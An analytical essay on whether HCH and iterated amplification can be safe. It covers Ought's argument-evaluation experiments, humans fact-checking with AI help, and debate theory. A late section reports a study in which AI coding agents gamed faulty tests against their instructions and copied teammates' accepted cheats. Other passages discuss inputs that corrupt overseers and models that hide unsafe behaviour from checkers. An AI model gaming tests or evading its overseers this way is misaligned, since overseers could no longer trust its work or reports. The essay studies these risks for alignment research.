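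Christiano didn't expect to use this mechanism. He would instead add the experience to a database and trust the process that makes decisions from it, aiming for fewer errors in the first place. Either way, somebody has to report the damage. A broken vase is easy to see, but when a system has begun to keep its user uninformed, nobody reports it. The problems Saunders' post discusses are largely of this second kind.

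### Does the translator support the manual?

Saunders' comparison of Bob to a translator looks different after this exchange, but it still illustrates well how a trained person can stand in for an enormous table.

But nobody wrote down the rules a translator uses to turn English into German. Teachers explain some grammar and correct mistakes, while the student brings a native language, years of reading and a sense of what people are likely to mean. The translator is reliable largely because of things her teachers couldn't have put in a manual, which is why Dai chose translation to illustrate the opposite point. Saunders wrote that the team's preparations *cause* the safety of the system, but the analogy suggests that they are only part of the cause and that the person who reads the manual is another part.

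Saunders can still make a weaker claim, that Alice's team doesn't need to have written every rule in Bob's head if it knows what he will do. He did include the team's experiments and its model of Bob among the preparations. We trust translators on a similar basis, because we have seen their work. But any bilingual reader can tell whether a German sentence is right, while no one is comparably qualified to judge whether a decomposition is corrigible, since Christiano himself didn't know exactly what the overseer should do. Until someone is, Alice could predict what Bob will do and still not know whether he is safe.

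### Old-fashioned AI and drifting meanings

Another commenter on the 2019 post agreed with Saunders that human-like reasoning wasn't the main reason to trust HCH. They also thought the two designed scenarios sounded a lot like "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write the rules by hand. If so, HCH does little to explain what a safe system would compute, and writing the rules is still the hard part.

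Saunders didn't dispute the resemblance. He thought HCH could make an aligned system of this sort easier to specify, but he found this hard to argue rigorously without an actual specification, which he hoped to produce along the way. It might be easier because each rule has to deal with only one small question and can send the rest elsewhere. But his reply is a plan for research, and the objection stands until somebody does that research.

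A third commenter feared that errors would build up in HCH, as they do when children play at whispering a message down a line, because each worker understands words a little differently. The commenter thought this especially likely in the Mechanical Turk scenario. Saunders agreed that the problem needed attention. A manual could define terms and give examples of how to interpret questions, and the people writing a table could coordinate.

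Better definitions would help, though how much depends on the length of the chain. As an invented example, suppose each step preserves the meaning of a question 99% of the time and no one corrects errors along the way. The question then keeps its meaning through ten steps about 90% of the time, and through a hundred steps about 37% of the time. If better definitions raise the rate for each step to 99.9%, the hundred-step figure rises to about 90%. The strict definition of HCH removes one source of drift, because copies of a single person share a vocabulary. They can still misread a message for lack of context, and when they do, they are likely to misread it in the same way.

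### Perhaps the human needn't be wise

By 2021 Christiano was describing a much less demanding job for the human. In a question-and-answer thread, someone worried that the human might have motives that got in the way of answering the question. A person with enormous computing power might, for altruistic reasons, want to put out the information that would do the most good in the world, and give direct answers only to stay on the project. A model that learned from him would be learning from someone who was partly deceiving its designers.

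Christiano mostly didn't think this was a major issue. He pictured the human as part of a real process, like the ones companies already used with contractors, with coaching and discussions of difficult cases, rather than as an isolated individual. The people involved wouldn't make many judgments about values directly, and he said they "don't need to be super creative or wise". Their job was to help construct a process that responds appropriately to evidence. They would make mistakes, some of them systematic, but he thought most such mistakes wouldn't add up to large-scale pursuit of a goal inside HCH, and the team could monitor them.

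The questioner admitted picturing a lone human, but still held that anyone who can write free text makes an implicit value judgment with every decision. A model would learn what people produce when they try to convey the behaviour the designers had in mind, not simply the behaviour itself, and it might infer things about those people from the pattern of their errors.

Christiano's remarks contradict Saunders on the quality of the human, since Bob can be an ordinary contractor. They seem closer to his view of the surrounding design, since somebody coaches the contractors, watches for systematic errors and decides what to do about the hard cases, much as Alice's team does. The claim that most errors are harmless also doesn't settle the case that worried Christiano in 2018, because asking for the best behaviour according to a fixed description of the user's values is an error that does lead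 to large-scale pursuit of a goal. The contractors don't need to be wise enough to discover that, as long as someone has discovered it and told them.

### Telling people what not to run

In a later discussion of whether HCH is aligned, one of its defenders said that HCH is just a group of humans, whom designers can instruct not to do dumb things like running arbitrary Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer, so the instruction effectively bans running programs that nobody has vetted. Running such programs is the sort of accident Saunders feared when he wrote about handing control to an unsafe computational process.

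A critic called the remark misleading. It isn't clear how overseers who see only small inputs could do complex tasks without running arbitrary programs, and overseers who see large inputs are open to attacks. The defender answered that this was an objection to HCH's competitiveness (its ability to keep up with other AI systems), not to its alignment. The critic replied that alignment would then be trivial, because one could tell the humans to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling HCH aligned is informative only if one also specifies how capable it has to be.

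The defender conceded the point but argued that an HCH made of actual people with careful instructions was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. That may be right, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who needs the system to be both competitive and aligned, because a designer who finds it too weak will be tempted to relax the instructions.

The ban also relies on somebody recognising a program when it starts. A copy who launches one on a computer knows he is doing so. But a large tree can also run a program by hand, with each copy carrying out one small step, like Dai's human transistors. The tree could then break the ban even though every copy was following it, as far as he could tell from the few words in front of him. The defender wanted overseers who see much more than a few words, and doubted that low-bandwidth overseers could do very much.

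## What would have to be shown about the people, and what have experiments found?

In Saunders' designed scenarios, Alice's team vouches for the system with its safety knowledge, proofs and demonstrations. To call iterated amplification safe, the team would have to show at least that:

1. no input the overseer is allowed to see can corrupt them;
2. people follow the procedure, and the team can predict what they will do;
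3. a group of corrigible people is itself corrigible;
4. distillation preserves all of this in the trained model.

Researchers have run experiments on how well people follow a procedure. On the other points, there is mostly argument and some evidence from related fields.

### Searching for inputs that corrupt the overseer

Christiano thought people could test by brute force whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. By his rounding, someone who thinks up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year. Ten people produce 2 million, so the whole search would take them

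100,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 50 years.

He expected the real search to be much easier. One session of thinking can yield many questions, and people need to test only the ones that look like possible attacks. Testers who look for attacks might also find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as testers who draw questions at random, which would cut the 50 years to between five years and 18 days. Christiano would have been surprised if the search turned up an attack on a careful overseer, and he suspected that designers could strengthen the overseer against any attack it did find.

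He proposed this but reported no results. Even if testers drew 100 million questions at random from a larger set and found no attack, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 100 million are attacks. In the tree of 1.1 billion people described earlier, with one question each, that still allows about 33 attacks, and one is enough if it spreads. If the permitted set has just 100 million questions, testers can check them all, but the result applies only to the overseer they test. Christiano expected vulnerability to vary from person to person and had a well-briefed researcher in mind, so Alice would have to repeat the search with Bob as the overseer.

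### Do people find a good procedure by themselves?

Ought, where Saunders worked from May 2019, tested parts of the scheme with real people. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge has to decide what a critic thought of a music album. The judge can read at most 650 characters, which is too few to cover the whole review. Two experts who have read the review propose different answers, and one of them is trying to deceive the judge. The judge may ask up to six questions. Each question starts a new round, in which another judge decides which expert answered honestly. Neither expert can lie about the review's exact wording.

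Ought had expected people trying to win to develop good strategies as long as it set the rules and gave feedback, but they mostly didn't. Players found tactics that suited this game and these reviews, while Ought wanted strategies that would work on open-ended questions generally. It decided that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, needed to concentrate on the problem, and that its own staff would design the strategies from then on.

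This is probably the best evidence for Saunders' claim, because motivated people with plenty of feedback failed to find a good general procedure. But Ought's staff found it hard too, and none of the strategies Ought had collected by October 2019 seemed sufficient. One of them, from Christiano and Saunders, was to always ask the experts what procedure to use and then follow it. The experience is therefore better evidence that a manual is needed than that anyone can write one.

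### One step of an argument at a time

Saunders and four colleagues at Ought reported a simpler test in January 2020, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims under the claim, with short quotations to support them. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the tree and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the claim counted as false.

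The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, each of which came in three versions: the bare claim, the claim with quotations, and the claim with subclaims and quotations. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. At least four people judged each step, so the researchers also had to choose whose estimate would count and how high it had to be for the step to pass. These are the results for the deepest trees under four choices, the first of which the researchers picked after seeing the data because it worked well:

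| Whose estimate counts | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most sceptical judge's, or nearly | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| The most sceptical judge's, or nearly | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| A fairly sceptical judge's (25th percentile) | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The middle judge's | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims that they judged correctly. In the top row, the judges accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected 14 other true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

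Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average they usually rated even false claims as more likely true than not. The best settings therefore rely on the most sceptical judge.

Some of the failures look like the ones Wei Dai predicted for overseers who see only fragments. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the critic called them "kids" and "brats", by which he meant immature people in their twenties, but this was clear only from details scattered through the review, not from any short quotation. In another tree, judges failed to notice that the subclaims showed the critic was glad a banned film was reaching audiences, but not that he was glad about its political message.

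The researchers proposed but hadn't yet tried better instructions and training for judges, more practice with feedback, smaller steps in bigger trees, and rebuttals in the experts' own words. The deepest trees didn't clearly beat the shallower ones, even though some of their judges had more text to read.

People applied through Ought's *Participate in Experiments* web page, and Ought said many of the applications were strong. It didn't report how it trained the judges, except that their instructions changed slightly during the experiment. It also didn't compare trained judges with untrained ones, so the experiment can't show whether a manual would have helped. The experiment measured accuracy, but a tree that is right about every film could still fail to be corrigible, for example by recommending a plan that keeps its user uninformed.

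Wei Dai commented on the announcement by Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, and found the results not very conclusive. He asked whether they were the last, since he could find nothing more recent.

### People with AI assistants

In iterated amplification, the overseer reads what AI assistants send back and decides what to do with it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a task of this kind at Google DeepMind. They paid non-specialist online workers to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was more accurate than the workers overall (87.7% against 75.1%), but the workers were more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest.

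The researchers tried different kinds of help on those sentences. When workers saw only the search results and quotations the assistant had found, their accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where the assistant was right but adopted its mistakes, despite several warnings that it could mislead them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes the same risk, that a rater given a persuasive explanation may always defer.

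The workers seem to have improved with practice: the same pool of people scored 82.7% without help in a later round, up from 75.1%, although weaker workers may have dropped out in between. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing trained people with untrained ones. In the later round, the quotations no longer helped, and showing workers the assistant's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

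Alice's model of Bob from his first week may therefore be wrong by his tenth. He may also handle an assistant's answer differently if her team changes how the screen presents it. The copies in HCH avoid the first problem because they never gain experience, but the real people who train a model do gain it.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

Ought planned to reduce careless errors by giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote, but voting doesn't remove errors that most people share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, deals with these shared errors in debate. Debate is a method related to amplification, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

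The theory of debate, like HCH, starts from a tree of questions too big to work through in full, with people answering at the ends of the branches. It assumes that the combination of these people and the rest of the procedure is safe, and it treats training the judges as part of designing the rest of the procedure. This is close to Saunders' position.

UK AISI then asks what can be done if people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One option is to let the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human answers on at most a fraction ε of all questions. With perfect debaters, a claim survives only if it has an argument that doesn't depend on any such small set of answers.

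This protection depends on which questions are used to measure how often people are wrong. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, while the debaters learn to ask almost only questions from that 1%. Christiano's search for attacks has the same weakness, since the questions deep in a tree may look nothing like the ones testers think of.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no answer key. The reply was that larger and more expert teams could check some answers. If that failed, designers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. This second method would find the largest margin of safety that still lets the system make progress, but it wouldn't measure how often people are wrong.

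### Aligned parts and an unaligned whole

Even perfectly reliable people might not make a corrigible group. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows only English produces fluent Chinese by following written rules. Yudkowsky argued that the room can understand things the man doesn't. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order. Similarly, if the room produced a harmful plan, his good intentions wouldn't affect the plan.

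Yudkowsky's test case was a tree of people who start the day knowing arithmetic, learn some algebra by the evening, and then stop. He asked whether they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires an understanding of calculus. If they did, he argued, they would be running a program that none of them understood. Letting them break the rules whenever they saw fit wouldn't help, because none of them could tell whether the method was serving good ends or bad ones.

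Christiano agreed that aligned people can carry out unaligned optimisation, in which case "we're back to square one". His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He later stressed that this was a goal and listed pressures that could defeat it. These included the self-spreading patterns and harmful copies he had already worried about, as well as people optimising deliberately to stay competitive. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far thinking can be divided up, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

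Ought's work bears on this a little. It began by having people split up tasks, and found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. In March 2019 it switched to splitting up the checking of an expert's answer, but the trees still grew. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without answering the top-level question. This shows that dividing work takes a lot of time and labor, but leaves open whether a finished tree would be corrigible.

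Existing organisations offer a rougher comparison. John Wentworth, a critic of HCH, said that the startups of about 20 people where he had worked had plenty of coordination problems, even though everyone broadly wanted the same thing. He expected people in HCH to reflexively play down evidence against their own answers, and expected answers defended this way to travel further up the tree. Wei Dai, who was also sceptical of HCH, wasn't convinced. He thought conflicting interests explained much of what goes wrong in human institutions, whereas copies of one person share their interests and HCH has unlimited free labour. Wentworth relied on personal experience and Dai mostly on economic theory, so neither showed much about what a tree of copies would do.

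### When a model takes the person's place

Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as the person, but he worried about inexact imitation. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that the program solves the cube, but checking that it doesn't also do something else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, is much harder. Similarly, a model that people can't tell apart from a human may differ from one in any way they can't detect.

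Christiano didn't expect exact imitation either. He hoped to have a smarter overseer examine the model's reasoning, and to find the situations where the model was most likely to behave badly. He considered both problems hard.

There is little direct evidence on whether distillation preserves an overseer's good habits. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break down estimation questions, such as how many cells are in a tiny frog. Its steps matched human ones 15% of the time. Current models would surely do better, but matching a person's steps wouldn't show that a model is corrigible.

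There is more evidence on how models behave in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

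This isn't a test of HCH. The agents were AI models writing code, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents could also read their teammates' work, whereas copies in HCH see only the questions put to them and the answers to their own. Still, a teammate's cheat works as an attack in Christiano's sense, and it is far more ordinary than a misleading philosophical argument. Catching a cheat didn't always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

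The study is also a warning for anyone writing a manual, because every agent had the rule in its instructions and many still broke it. The wording of the other instructions mattered a great deal. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. With neither that sentence nor teammates' work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated.

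Some results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat, so the choice of model matters as much as the choice of human might. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning helped much less once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82% still cheated.

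Starting afresh may also protect a group. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat and moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again. When new agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. The copies in HCH always start afresh, but a corrupted answer can still reach them.

### HCH in current oversight research

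In a 2023 discussion of OpenAI's plans for aligning very capable AI, Christiano said that the case for their safety depended on whether teams of weak agents could compete against strong ones, not on whether HCH was good. Jan Leike, who co-led that work at OpenAI, understood the question to be whether a smart agent could sneak malicious code past a motivated human with a similarly smart AI assistant. This requires the human to be good at catching problems, but doesn't require anyone to trust the conclusions of a vast tree of copies.

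Christiano thought debate and amplification were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major new ideas. One obstacle is that a long argument can have so many steps that nobody can find the flaw in it. But he described splitting up tasks as a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the leading labs.

Saunders' two questions about HCH still arise in the theory of debate, where researchers warn that systematic human bias can make the tree fail before anyone trains a model.

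This matters more now that labs want AI agents to do alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training pressure will concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes. A forum version of the paper adds that debate and similar methods may not work because they have no good way to combine evidence that isn't independent. HCH has an extreme form of this problem because every answer in the tree comes from the same person.
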